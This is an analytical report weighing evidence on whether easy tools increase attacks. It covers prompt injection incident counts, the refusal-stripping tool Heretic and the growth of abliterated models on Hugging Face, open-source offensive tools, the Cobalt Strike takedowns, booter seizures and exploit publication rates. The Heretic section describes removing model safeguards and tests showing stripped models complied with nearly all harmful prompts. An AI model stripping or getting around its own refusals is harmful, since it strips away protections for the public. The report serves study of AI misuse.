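In none of these cases has anyone established that the attacker used a free public toolkit.

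### How much the lack of evidence proves

An attack with a toolkit reaches the public record only if the victim notices it, reports it and can tell how the attacker did it. Suppose, with invented figures, that victims notice 20% of toolkit attacks and publicly report 20% of those, and that 10% of the reports identify the toolkit. Then only 0.4% of attacks leave a record that names a toolkit (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004). If attacks are independent of one another, the chance of finding no such record after N attacks is:

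P(no record) = (1 − 0.004)ᴺ

The chance that no attack would be on record is about 37% after 250 attacks and about 2% after 1,000. On these figures, finding nothing is strong evidence against thousands of toolkit attacks but weak evidence against a few hundred.

Companies can also report incidents without telling the public. MITRE (2024) launched a scheme in which trusted contributors exchange protected and anonymised data about AI incidents. This may encourage reporting, but outsiders can't use the data to count attacks.

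OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes rankings of software risks, gives another reason for low counts. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP's August 2026 list ranks prompt injection first among the risks of language model applications, although it would not make the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP argues that security teams work hard to stop it, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but a low count could also result from fewer attacks, and prompt injection's first place reflects practitioners' fears. For leaks of sensitive information, which rank second, practitioners' fears closely match the recorded incidents.

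In both the phishing study and Google's scan, researchers found attackers using mostly simple methods. Under-reporting explains less of this finding, because the researchers examined logs and web pages directly instead of relying on victims' reports. The security companies that report little criminal use of prompt injection have a commercial interest in making the threat sound large, which makes that part of their accounts more credible.

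Sceptics can add that criminals have had plenty of time to adopt these tools. Phishing is profitable, and CleverHans and ART had been free for years by July 2022, yet the phishers whose pages the researchers examined were still blurring logos. Investigators have often caught criminals with free network attack tools, so criminals are not generally reluctant to use free software. Forecasts of a surge have also been wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 prediction by the research company Gartner that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples.

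People who expect more attacks argue that the older evidence comes from a time when few models could act on what they read. A phisher who gets a model to misread a logo keeps one more page online, but an AI agent that can send email or make payments is a far more valuable target. Google expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated as agents grow more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper. Proofpoint reports increasing activity on criminal forums, and Unit 42 reports that attackers are pursuing more harmful aims than before.

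The sceptics are more convincing about computed attacks against filters, where simple tricks take little effort and attackers have little access to the models. The forecast of growth is more convincing for prompt injection. But a rise in prompt injection alone would not show that toolkits were to blame, because more valuable targets would attract more attackers even if the tools stayed the same.

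Companies that run chatbots could look for toolkit use in their own logs. Scanners often send prompts from published collections, so a company could search for those prompts and exclude the tests it had authorised. The search would miss attackers who reworded the prompts, and some matches would come from curious users or researchers. Even so, repeating the search before and after the release of an easier scanner would give better evidence of toolkit use than another count of public incidents.

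## Refusal-stripped models before and after an automatic tool

Refusal-stripped models already allow a partial before-and-after comparison of this kind. In 2024, researchers described abliteration, one method of removing a model's refusals, and a free tool called Heretic later automated it. The method stayed much the same while the skill it required fell sharply, so the comparison comes close to isolating a change in usability.

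Removing a model's refusals used to require knowledge of its internals, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). With the automatic tool Heretic, it can take a few minutes, as NPR reported in May in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). In *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, Orr (2026) reports that the AI security company Alice used Heretic on six models and then sent them 110 harmful prompts. The altered models complied with 96% to 100% of the prompts, including one model that had previously refused them all. Orr reports only whether the models complied, not whether their answers were correct.

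Heretic's first packaged version came out on November 16, 2025, according to *recent updates for heretic-llm* (2025), a release log from PyPI, the public index of Python software. The code had been on GitHub since at least September 30, when Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, recorded it with one star. Hardly anyone seems to have used it that early, since 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October.

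### What grew, and when

Most of the figures concern Hugging Face, the main website for sharing downloadable models. The longest series comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which traced how models on the site were derived from one another to find those without safeguards.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated models on Hugging Face | About 600 (2024) | Over 6,000 (May 2026) | WYSU |
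| New original stripped models per month | 89 (January 2024 to October 2025) | 338 (November 2025 to early March 2026) | 10a Labs |
| New models without safeguards per month, including copies | 42 (April 2023) | 872 (March 2025) | Lin and colleagues |
| New GitHub applications using stripped models per month | About 30 (mid-2024) | 140 to 188 (late 2025) | 10a Labs |
| Heretic's GitHub stars | 1 (September 2025) | 17,800 (April 2026) | Ecosyste.ms, Orr |

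The tenfold rise in the first row is weak evidence of Heretic's effect, because the two dates are more than a year apart and the total would have grown even if people had kept uploading at a constant rate.

The monthly rates for original models are better evidence. 10a Labs separated originals from compressed copies, which other people make so that a model can run on a home computer. Output of originals nearly quadrupled, and the change was abrupt. In November 2025, the month of the release, Heretic produced 132 originals, or 55.5% of the total. Gradual trends, such as growing public interest in AI, rarely cause such a jump within a month.

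On a rough estimate, Heretic accounts for at most about three quarters of the increase. It made 54% of the originals in early 2026. If its share was about the same throughout the later period, it produced roughly 183 of the 338 models a month. Other methods produced the remaining 155, up from an average of 89 before, so something besides the tool was also raising output. Heretic accounts for less of the increase if some of its users would otherwise have used an older method.

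The monthly number of originals could also have been rising before the release, which the 22-month average would not show. 10a Labs gives no month-by-month figures for originals, but its November numbers imply that other methods produced about 106 that month. The rate just before the release was therefore probably not far above 89, unless many people switched to Heretic immediately.

The number of accounts that had published an original grew from about 640 to 1,055. New accounts averaged about 29 per month before the release and 92 per month after it, which fits the idea that easier tools bring in new people. Heretic's users were also more likely to continue. Just under half published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of the people who removed refusals through further training. But a new account is not necessarily a new person, and nobody has checked how much the newcomers knew.

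Two of the other series started rising before Heretic existed. Lin and colleagues' monthly count had grown about twentyfold by March 2025, eight months before the release. Three quarters of the models they counted were compressed copies, and some had never been trained to refuse, so their numbers can't be combined with those of 10a Labs. Applications built on stripped models began to multiply faster in mid-2025. 10a Labs connects this to Ollama, a program that makes it simple to run a model at home, which 43% of the applications mention in their instructions. If that is right, usability did matter, but applications depended on how easy the models were to run, while Heretic only made them easier to produce.

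GitHub stars rose steeply only after February 2026, about three months after the jump in output, so using them to date the change would have placed it too late.

Detection bias may also account for some of the measured growth. 10a Labs searched largely by keyword, and code reproduced in *reaper-abliteration analysis* (2026) shows that Heretic drafts a description of each finished model and includes the tool's name in it. Models made by hand may have no such label, so the search probably missed more of them. The growth could also be understated, because Heretic may have produced some of the 21% of originals that gave no sign of how they were altered. An AI classifier sorted all the models, and no person checked its accuracy.

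### Other reasons for the rise

Hugging Face was also growing fast. Lin and colleagues put it at 700,000 models in June 2024, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied 2 million a little over a year later. If the site kept growing at that rate, it would have been more than five times as large in May 2026 as in June 2024, and its overall growth could explain much of the tenfold rise in abliterated models.

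Open models were also getting better, which gives people more reason to alter them. Models from Chinese companies accounted for 1% of new stripped models in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models. The whole shift happened before Heretic, so the arrival of new open models can change what people produce even without a new tool. More recent open models are also more useful to criminals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3, one of these models, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

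A larger audience would have a similar effect. *The ATOM Report* (2026) records more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open models between November 2023 and March 2026. If even a small fraction of those users preferred a model without refusals, they would create considerable demand.

A few busy accounts can inflate the model counts. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies that 10a Labs found. One person's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by others, and another account used Heretic on 72 model families in 79 days. Prolific uploaders can't explain the growth in the number of accounts, but they make the number of models a poor measure of how many people are involved.

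Downloads are just as concentrated. In Lin and colleagues' data, the average model had 15,461 downloads, but only about 8% had more than 10,000. The most popular, with nearly 20 million, was a basic model that its developer had released without safeguards, rather than a stripped model. By April 2026, according to *reaper-abliteration analysis*, one uploader's 22 stripped models had more than 5 million combined downloads a month. As with the attack toolkits, the number of downloads is not the number of users.

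None of these studies tracks a comparison group, such as ordinary modified models that Heretic did not make easier to produce, so they can't measure how much each explanation contributed. Still, the sudden jump in November is hard to explain without Heretic, so it is good evidence that the tool increased the production of stripped models, though it doesn't show whether their misuse also increased.

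### Evidence of harmful use

People who want a model that never refuses can download one that somebody else has altered, so they don't need to run Heretic. This was already easy before November 2025. The tool may give them more altered models to choose from and make altered versions of new models available sooner, but it saves them little work. Its effect on misuse could therefore be much smaller than its effect on the number of these models produced.

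Criminals were using such models before Heretic. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about them on three underground forums, where experienced users gave newcomers instructions and shared scripts. They also found 52 web services and 229 GitHub applications that used models without safeguards. Some offered help with hacking or malicious code, though sexual content and unrestricted chat were more common. Of the 11,598 models in the study, 30% were advertised for sexual role-play and under 4% for offensive cybersecurity.

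10a Labs classed 411 of 1,643 GitHub applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. It called the rest ambiguous and had no category for legitimate ones, so the result can't show how much of the use is harmless. The same unchecked classifier assigned these labels, and publishing a program for writing malware doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack.

The evidence from after the release is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. This is the most direct link between the tool and crime, but nobody knows whether the first user took the recommendation. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. NPR does not say which model or whether anyone confirmed the claim.

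In a pilot reported in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The two refusal-stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Ordinary models often helped too. Across all 27 models, about a third of responses gave real help beyond what a web search would provide, and compliance varied between 17% and 42% depending on the reason given for the request.

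These results suggest that a would-be attacker can get some help without a stripped model, but that a stripped model almost always complies at the first attempt. Tech Against Terrorism wrote the requests itself, so the pilot measures what the models would do for a terrorist, not how many terrorists use them. The organisation also keeps a tally of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant. The tally covers at least 11 tools and does not isolate stripped models, so it can't show whether their spread made any difference.

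### Why nobody can observe private use

A company that runs a chatbot can read its logs, close accounts and report users to the police. A downloaded model can run offline on the user's own computer, so neither its developer nor Hugging Face receives a record of the prompts. The download leaves a trace, but the user can then ask the model any number of questions and pass copies to others.

Outsiders therefore learn about misuse only when somebody talks about it, publishes a program, or leaves evidence on a computer that the police search. Careful users do none of these things. The public record would look much the same whether private misuse was common or almost absent, so the lack of documented cases is weaker evidence here than it was for phishing pages or prompt injection, which researchers could look for on the public web.

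This privacy may matter more to a criminal than the missing refusals, because the company behind a commercial chatbot can see attempts to talk it into helping. If so, easier ways of running models at home could matter more for misuse than easier ways of altering them.

### The defence of stripped models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, describes removing refusals as removing censorship. He told NPR that AI models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that criminals use them because criminals use tools. Stokel-Walker quotes him as saying that Heretic "turns a model into an answering machine". He also argues that a few large companies now decide which questions a model may answer, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power permanently.

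The comparison with a search engine fits a model that supplies facts better than one that writes a working program or encourages its user. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, worries most about the encouragement. He describes stripped models responding enthusiastically to violent plans, which could push an isolated person further towards violence.

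Hunter also thinks police could legitimately use a stripped model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals as uses. An ordinary model may refuse such work because the requests look the same as an attacker's. Nobody has counted these users either, because they too work on their own machines. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers behind the 2024 work, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether websites should host the models.

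Hugging Face has not made clear which refusal-stripped models it allows. Its rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but removing a model's refusals does not prove that it was designed for either purpose. In October 2026 the company took down a model whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks. It left up others with similar descriptions and did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently.

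Removing a model from Hugging Face may achieve little once others have copied it. One account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from the site after 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that the models still circulate. Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available in case platforms start removing abliterated models. 10a Labs argues that acting against the few accounts that make most of the copies would affect supply more than acting against the many people who make the originals.

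## Criminal use of free security tools, and what cutting access did

Attacks on computer networks leave investigators more to examine than people who run stripped models at home do. Malware on a victim's machine may contain code from a public tool, and anyone who scans the internet can find many of the servers that intruders use to control infected machines. Security companies have used this evidence to identify which public tools attackers use. In a few cases, companies or police have cut off access to a popular tool or service, which gives some idea of whether attackers gave up or switched to something else.

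### Which public tools attackers adopted

Security professionals have long argued about whether to publish offensive security tools. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, observed that neither side had much evidence and tried to supply some by mapping which attackers used which open-source tools (Litvak, 2020, *VB2020*).

*The OST map*, the summary of Litvak's talk at the Virus Bulletin conference, describes the method. Intezer compiled well-known tools, translating their source code into the instructions a computer runs. The result varies with the compiler's settings, so the researchers tried many settings to generate every code pattern they could. They then searched for these patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. A match suggests that the malware's author copied code from the tool. Security companies had already attributed thousands of samples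 to particular groups, so Litvak could often tell who had copied it. For tools written as scripts, he relied on published reports of attacks.

Accounts of the study's size differ. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives 129 tools, while The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* gives 109, made up of 29 scripts and 80 tools that Litvak searched for by their code. Both describe wide adoption, and ZDNet's examples include the criminal operation TrickBot and the state-backed group DarkHotel.

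| Purpose of the tool | Adoption by attackers | Leading projects |
|---|---|---|
| Running code inside another program's memory | Among the most common | ReflectiveDllInjection, MemoryModule |
| Controlling an infected machine remotely | Among the most common | Empire, PowerSploit, Quasar |
| Moving from one machine to others | Dominated by one tool | Mimikatz |
| Getting past Windows permission prompts | Dominated by one tool, except among Asian groups | UACME; Win7Elevate in Asia |
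| Stealing passwords and other credentials | Unpopular | None named |

Ease of use doesn't fully explain which tools attackers chose. Litvak thought they ignored the free credential stealers because underground forums offered better ones. ZDNet suggests that Asian groups preferred Win7Elevate because Windows 7 was more widespread among targets in their region.

According to ZDNet, Litvak found that attackers rarely used tools with complex features that took a deeper understanding, even when the tools were obviously useful for attacks. Critics of easy tools would expect this result, and few other studies compare easy and difficult tools. But ZDNet doesn't report how many tools Litvak counted as complex, how he judged complexity or how much less often attackers used the complex tools.

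The method could also partly explain the finding. The Daily Swig describes three groups of attackers in Litvak's study. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and often forgot to remove telltale text from it. A middle group, mostly criminals, customised the tools, and the most skilled built them into their own software or used them subtly. People who can handle a complex tool are probably also the most likely to rewrite it, so a search for the original code could miss them. Complex tools may also do jobs that few attackers need. The result therefore suggests that difficulty discourages criminals, but it can't show by how much.

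Litvak nevertheless concluded from it that researchers who publish attack tools should make them more complex. This would also put off well-meaning beginners, including small firms with no security specialist. For researchers who can't do that, he suggested putting odd values in the code so that defenders recognise it, which would not put beginners off. Mimikatz, for example, creates login tickets that last ten years by default, which is highly unusual. A skilled attacker can change such a value, but the least skilled group, which forgets to remove even obvious traces, may well leave it in.

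### What the server counts measure

After breaking into a network, an intruder usually needs a command-and-control server, a machine that sends orders to the infected computers and collects what they send back. The security company Recorded Future scanned the internet for such servers and found more than 10,000 during 2020, running over 80 families of software (*Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020*, 2021). The two most common were Cobalt Strike, with 1,441 servers, and Metasploit, with 1,122, together about a quarter of the total (Sheridan, *Cobalt Strike & Metasploit Tools Were Attacker Favorites in 2020*, 2021). Metasploit is free, while Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that criminals often use in pirated copies.

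Some of these servers belonged to professional testers with permission to attack. Recorded Future thought authorised tests were the more likely reason for the many Cobalt Strike and Metasploit servers at large American hosting companies. It also cites PwC and BlackBerry, who found that most of the Cobalt Strike installations they could examine were pirated or trial copies. So a large share of the use was probably unauthorised, but nobody can calculate the number of criminal servers from the published totals. The number of servers also differs from the number of break-ins, because one server can control many victims and one group can run many servers.

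Greg Lesnewich, an analyst at Recorded Future, told Sheridan that the two tools appeal to attackers of every skill level because they are accessible and well maintained. Online guides teach people how to use Cobalt Strike effectively if they don't already know. His explanation can't be checked against the server counts, which don't record why anyone chose a tool.

A forecast by Recorded Future comes closer to a test. The company expected attackers to adopt four newer free tools, Covenant, Octopus C2, Sliver and Mythic, more widely in 2021. Three of them had graphical interfaces, which the company said made them easier for less experienced operators, and all four had detailed documentation. A year later, Recorded Future's *2021 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2022) called the forecast "only partially correct". Use of Covenant, Sliver and Mythic had grown slightly, but attackers still relied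 on Cobalt Strike.

The failed forecast suggests that good interfaces and documentation aren't enough to make attackers switch from a tool that already works for them. It is weaker evidence on whether easy tools create new attackers, because the established tool also had plenty of guides and its source code had leaked. A better test would compare an easy tool with a difficult one that did the same job.

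### Why popular tools need not mean more crime

Many attackers in these studies did not need the tools. Lesnewich said that all the groups he had discussed could build their own. One of them was Turla, a Russian-linked espionage group that used Metasploit for the first stage of its attacks. Litvak told The Daily Swig that if such an attack failed, Turla would leave behind only traces of a program that anybody might have used. Metasploit made Turla harder to identify, but Turla would almost certainly have attacked without it, so it looks like the group substituted a free tool for its own.

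The tools are more likely to have added crime among less skilled attackers. Litvak (2020), in *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware*, says unsophisticated attackers use public tools to make up for research and development they can't do themselves. According to Trend Micro's *From Defense to Offense*, the simplest way to misuse a security tester's project is to run it unchanged. Without the tools, some of these attackers might have given up, and others might have bought malware on a forum, as users of credential stealers seem to have done. Neither Litvak's map nor the server counts can distinguish these two groups.

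A popular public tool can also make attackers easier to catch. Litvak's team searched for users of the MemoryModule library and found many samples of malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group, that security products had almost entirely missed. If Lazarus had written that part of the code itself, this search would not have found the malware. Lesnewich points out that defenders have extensive documentation on how to detect Cobalt Strike and Metasploit. An attacker who switches from private malware to a public tool may therefore do less damage, even though the switch adds to the tool's popularity.

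Litvak didn't think his study settled the argument, because there was no hard data on the benefits of publishing tools. He was most doubtful about remote-control programs and similar frameworks, which contain everything an attacker needs for the next break-in.

### The campaign against pirated Cobalt Strike

A better way to find out whether a tool leads to more attacks is to take it away from attackers. Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, has tried to cut off criminals' access to the program since 2023. It works with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health care providers share information about threats. In March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed the three to act against the servers and other infrastructure behind the criminals' attacks, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. They notify internet providers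 and national response teams, who help take the servers offline.

Police joined the effort through Operation Morpheus, a three-year investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA). In July 2024, investigators reported 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them. Fortra and its partners also seized more than 200 web domains, and Fortra kept changing the program to make it harder to pirate.

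In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. It did not explain how it had counted them. Investigators also cannot observe every copy in use. In 2020 Recorded Future found 393 Cobalt Strike servers that the usual detection methods had missed, and it expected there were more. If the campaign led criminals to hide their servers better, the observed number would have fallen faster than the true one.

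Faster takedowns alone could also produce a large fall. The number of servers online at any moment is roughly:

servers online = new servers per day × average days online

Suppose criminals set up ten new servers every day. Recorded Future found that control servers of all kinds lasted 54.8 days on average in 2020, which would put about 548 online at once. Fortra says it now takes less than two weeks worldwide to get a server taken down after detection. If servers lasted 14 days, only 140 would be online at once, 74% fewer, even though criminals were setting up as many as before. This may explain Fortra's figure, depending on whether the company counted copies online at one time or all the copies it saw over a period. Faster takedowns still help, because each one cuts the attacker's connection to the victims.

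Fortra says criminals now abuse the program far less often, but neither Fortra nor The Record reports whether the total number of break-ins fell, or whether the former users stopped or switched tools. They could have switched, since the four newer tools in Recorded Future's forecast were free and attackers already used them. The campaign is therefore fair evidence that an owner can make a pirated tool less available, but not that doing so stops attackers.

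### Why open-source tools are harder to withdraw

Fortra could act because the criminals' copies were unauthorised, but anyone is allowed to download and share an open-source toolkit. Most machine learning attack toolkits also run on the user's own computer and need no control server, so a scan of the internet would not find their users.

GitHub, a website that hosts such code, revised its rules in June 2021 to explicitly permit dual-use security tools, including exploit code published for research. It prohibits people from using the site to support an attack, for example by delivering malware to victims, and reserves the right to restrict a dual-use project in rare cases of very widespread abuse. These rules apply equally to tools that a beginner can run and tools that require an expert. As with stripped models, copies stay in circulation after a site removes a project. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain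 Capabilities* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, adds that attackers also buy tools, steal them or crack trial versions.

### Closing the easiest attack services

The most careful studies of attacks before and after attackers lost access to their tools cover DDoS-for-hire services, or booters. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working properly. Booters aren't free, typically costing $10 to $20 a month, but they are very easy to use. The customer enters a target on a web page, and the service launches the attack. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) bought attacks on their own network and found that the cheap packages peaked at about 7 gigabits per second, enough to knock out an unprotected website.

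Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, examined weekly attack numbers from June 2016 to April 2019. Their main data came from honeypots, decoy machines that look like the badly configured servers booters use to amplify traffic. They fitted a statistical model that allows for steady growth and for the time of year, since attacks vary with school holidays. In simplified form:

log(expected attacks) = trend + season + c × D

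D is 1 in the weeks when an event may have had an effect and 0 in all other weeks. The percentage change is then eᶜ − 1. For the FBI's seizure of 15 booter domains in December 2018, c was −0.393, and e to that power is about 0.68, so there were 32% fewer attacks than the model would otherwise have expected. Collier and colleagues found five such falls:

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
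| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues chose these periods by looking for weeks when attacks fell well below what the model predicted, and then matched them to known events. This makes a chance match more likely than if they had fixed the list in advance. Several other sentencings in the same years had no matching fall, and they accept that court cases had no consistent effect. But the differences between countries make coincidence less plausible. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but rose by 146% in the Netherlands.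 They think the rise was revenge, as Dutch police had led the operation.

Kopp and colleagues studied the FBI's 2018 seizure using different data, 122 days of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers. Requests to the servers that booters exploit fell sharply. In the 30 days after the seizure, daily traffic to one type of server at the exchange was 22.5% of its earlier level. But the researchers found no significant fall in the traffic that reached victims or in the number of systems under attack. Collier and colleagues suggest that such a short period could not account for seasonal changes. The two teams' results may also differ partly because of what each counted, since a honeypot records attempts to use a server in an attack and not the damage to the victim.

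A bigger operation began in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then working. It seized 13 more domains in May 2023. In the largest study, *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) applied a similar model to four datasets covering two years: two networks of honeypots, alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the attack totals that booters publish about themselves. They report that the first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks, and that the second had no significant effect in any dataset.

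Even the first result is uncertain, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. Vu and colleagues therefore also estimated the change around Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. Their coefficients convert to these percentages:

| Measure of attacks | December 2022, with seizures | Christmas 2021, without seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
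| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | −16% | −18% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | −1% (not significant) | −20% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

UDP and TCP are two ways of sending data over the internet, and booters are best known for UDP attacks. Only the AmpPot data show a much larger fall in UDP attacks with seizures than without. The estimates are also imprecise. The 39% fall in the first row could plausibly be anything from 3% to 62%. Vu and colleagues argue that the seizures probably contributed, because 2022 was the only year in which UDP attacks fell significantly in every dataset. But they treat the measured effect as an upper limit. Some of them had helped the police monitor and rank booters before the seizures, which gave them a reason to hope for a large effect, so their modest conclusion is more credible.

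### How attackers replaced what they had lost

After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters returned under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, half of them within 42 hours. The new sites looked much the same as the old ones but received 80% to 90% fewer visits. Attack numbers recovered anyway, and Vu and colleagues suggest that customers may have moved to new services or other methods of attack. In the booters' own totals, most of the recovery came from small new services, while the two largest booters, which police had not closed, stayed about the same size. After the 2018 seizures, by contrast, one surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market.

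Customers could switch easily because many similar services existed. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited seized sites visited more than one, so many customers already knew an alternative. The earlier model predicts little lasting change in this case, because police removed the cheapest method of attack while others remained at nearly the same price.

Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy, a simple way to hide one's address, and Vu and colleagues saw this as a sign that the users were unskilled. Such users matter most in the argument about usability. If they could easily have attacked by themselves, they would have had little reason to pay a booter. Easy services may therefore bring in attackers who lack the skill to act alone, although a temporary fall after a seizure doesn't prove it.

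Fear may also explain the falls. The seizures came with arrests, and the NCA set up fake booters to warn people who registered. Attacks fell by 24% for three weeks after the vDOS sentencing, even though it took no service offline. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA also bought Google advertisements to tell young people in Britain who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. On an index that starts at 100 for both countries, the slope of British attack numbers fell from 3.2 to −0.1, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. The United States serves as a comparison group, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a before-and-after count. The advertisements didn't make any booter harder to use, so attack numbers can change considerably while the tools stay the same.

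Two other cases separate the effect of convenience from other factors a little better. When HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section and banned booter advertisements, the booters kept running but were harder to find. Attacks stayed lower for 13 weeks, longer than after any police seizure, though the arrest seven weeks earlier of two men accused of running vDOS may have contributed. In the second case, PayPal closed accounts linked to booters. Collier and colleagues cite research showing that only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. vDOS apparently lost most of these customers because they would have had to learn another way of paying, though some may have found a different booter that was still easy to pay.

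## What happens after exploit code is published

Companies and police have rarely taken a tool away from attackers, but there are far more cases of published exploit code to study. Tens of thousands of software flaws become public every year, some with exploit code and most without, so researchers can compare how often attackers use the flaws in each group.

### How often attackers use flaws with public code

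The most extensive figures come from Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021). Kenna sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first. It commissioned the analysis from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, which combined Kenna's data with attack records from the security company Fortinet and other sources. The study covers 59,695 flaws that entered the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, from 2017 to 2020. Of these, 6.5% had public exploit code, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. For every 10,000 flaws, that works out as follows:

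| | Exploited | No recorded exploitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 130 | 520 | 650 |
| No public exploit code | 240 | 9,110 | 9,350 |
| Total | 370 | 9,630 | 10,000 |

Attackers exploited 20% of the flaws with public code (130 of 650), nearly 8 times the rate for flaws without it (about 2.6%, or 240 of 9,350). Public code is therefore a useful warning sign, but attackers seem to ignore most of it, since 80% of the flaws with public code had no recorded exploitation. Of the flaws that were exploited, 65% (240 of 370) had no public code.

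The ratio was similar in Kenna's first volume, which covered 94,077 flaws up to the end of 2017. Of these, 22.4% had public code, 1.8% were exploited, and 1.2% fell into both groups, so flaws with public code were about 7 times as likely to be exploited as those without it. But two thirds of the exploited flaws in the older data had public code, compared with one third in the newer data. Kenna explains that the CVE list has grown faster than the supply of exploits, and that Kenna now has more sources for detecting attacks. So the share of exploited flaws that have no public code depends partly on how thoroughly investigators look for attacks.

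More recent data agree with the newer figure. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), a study for Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a public exploit on record for 36.4%. Some of the other 64% or so may have had exploit code on websites that the centre does not collect from.

Public code is more strongly associated with the amount of exploitation. Among the flaws that attackers exploited, Kenna recorded nearly 15 times as much activity for those with public code as for those without, at six times as many organisations. It is unclear whether the first figure compares totals or averages per flaw, but either way, flaws with public code accounted for roughly nine tenths of all recorded activity. For flaws that let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely, there was nearly 30 times as much activity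 when code was public.

A few widely attacked flaws with public code may account for much of this by raising the average. In Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all exploited flaws never appeared at more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% appeared at more than 10%.

Still, the pattern fits a concern that easier attack toolkits may increase the number of attacks more than the number of attackers. Once code is public, criminals can build it into programs that scan the internet for vulnerable machines. But Kenna notes that legitimate security tools also include published code, and a sensor may not be able to distinguish an authorised test from an attack.

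### Why the ratio is not the effect of publishing

*Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found public exploit code for 14% of flaws rated critical but only 4% of those rated low. Exploit developers seem to prefer serious flaws that are easy to exploit, and criminals have reasons to want the same flaws. A flaw's attractiveness is therefore a confounder, because it can lead to both publication and attacks without one causing the other.

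A hypothetical example shows how much this could explain. Suppose 500 of 10,000 flaws are attractive, and attackers exploit 40% of these and 1.8% of the others, whether or not code is public. Also suppose researchers publish code for 310 of the attractive flaws and 340 of the others.

| Flaws | Number | Exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, with public code | 310 | 124 | 40% |
| Attractive, without public code | 190 | 76 | 40% |
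| Other, with public code | 340 | 6 | 1.8% |
| Other, without public code | 9,160 | 165 | 1.8% |
| **All with public code** | **650** | **130** | **20%** |
| **All without public code** | **9,350** | **241** | **2.6%** |

The last two rows match Kenna's figures almost exactly, although publishing code has no effect in this example. A ratio of 8 could therefore occur whether publishing code has a large effect, a small one or none.

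Researchers and criminals may not agree this closely about which flaws are attractive. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) compared flaws by the damage an attacker could do. The most serious class, which let an attacker read and alter everything on a system, made up 52% of the flaws that the security company Symantec had recorded attackers using, but only 18% of those with public code and 20% of all flaws. In this data, people who published exploits did not favour the most damaging flaws, so potential damage can't explain why attackers used flaws with public code more often.

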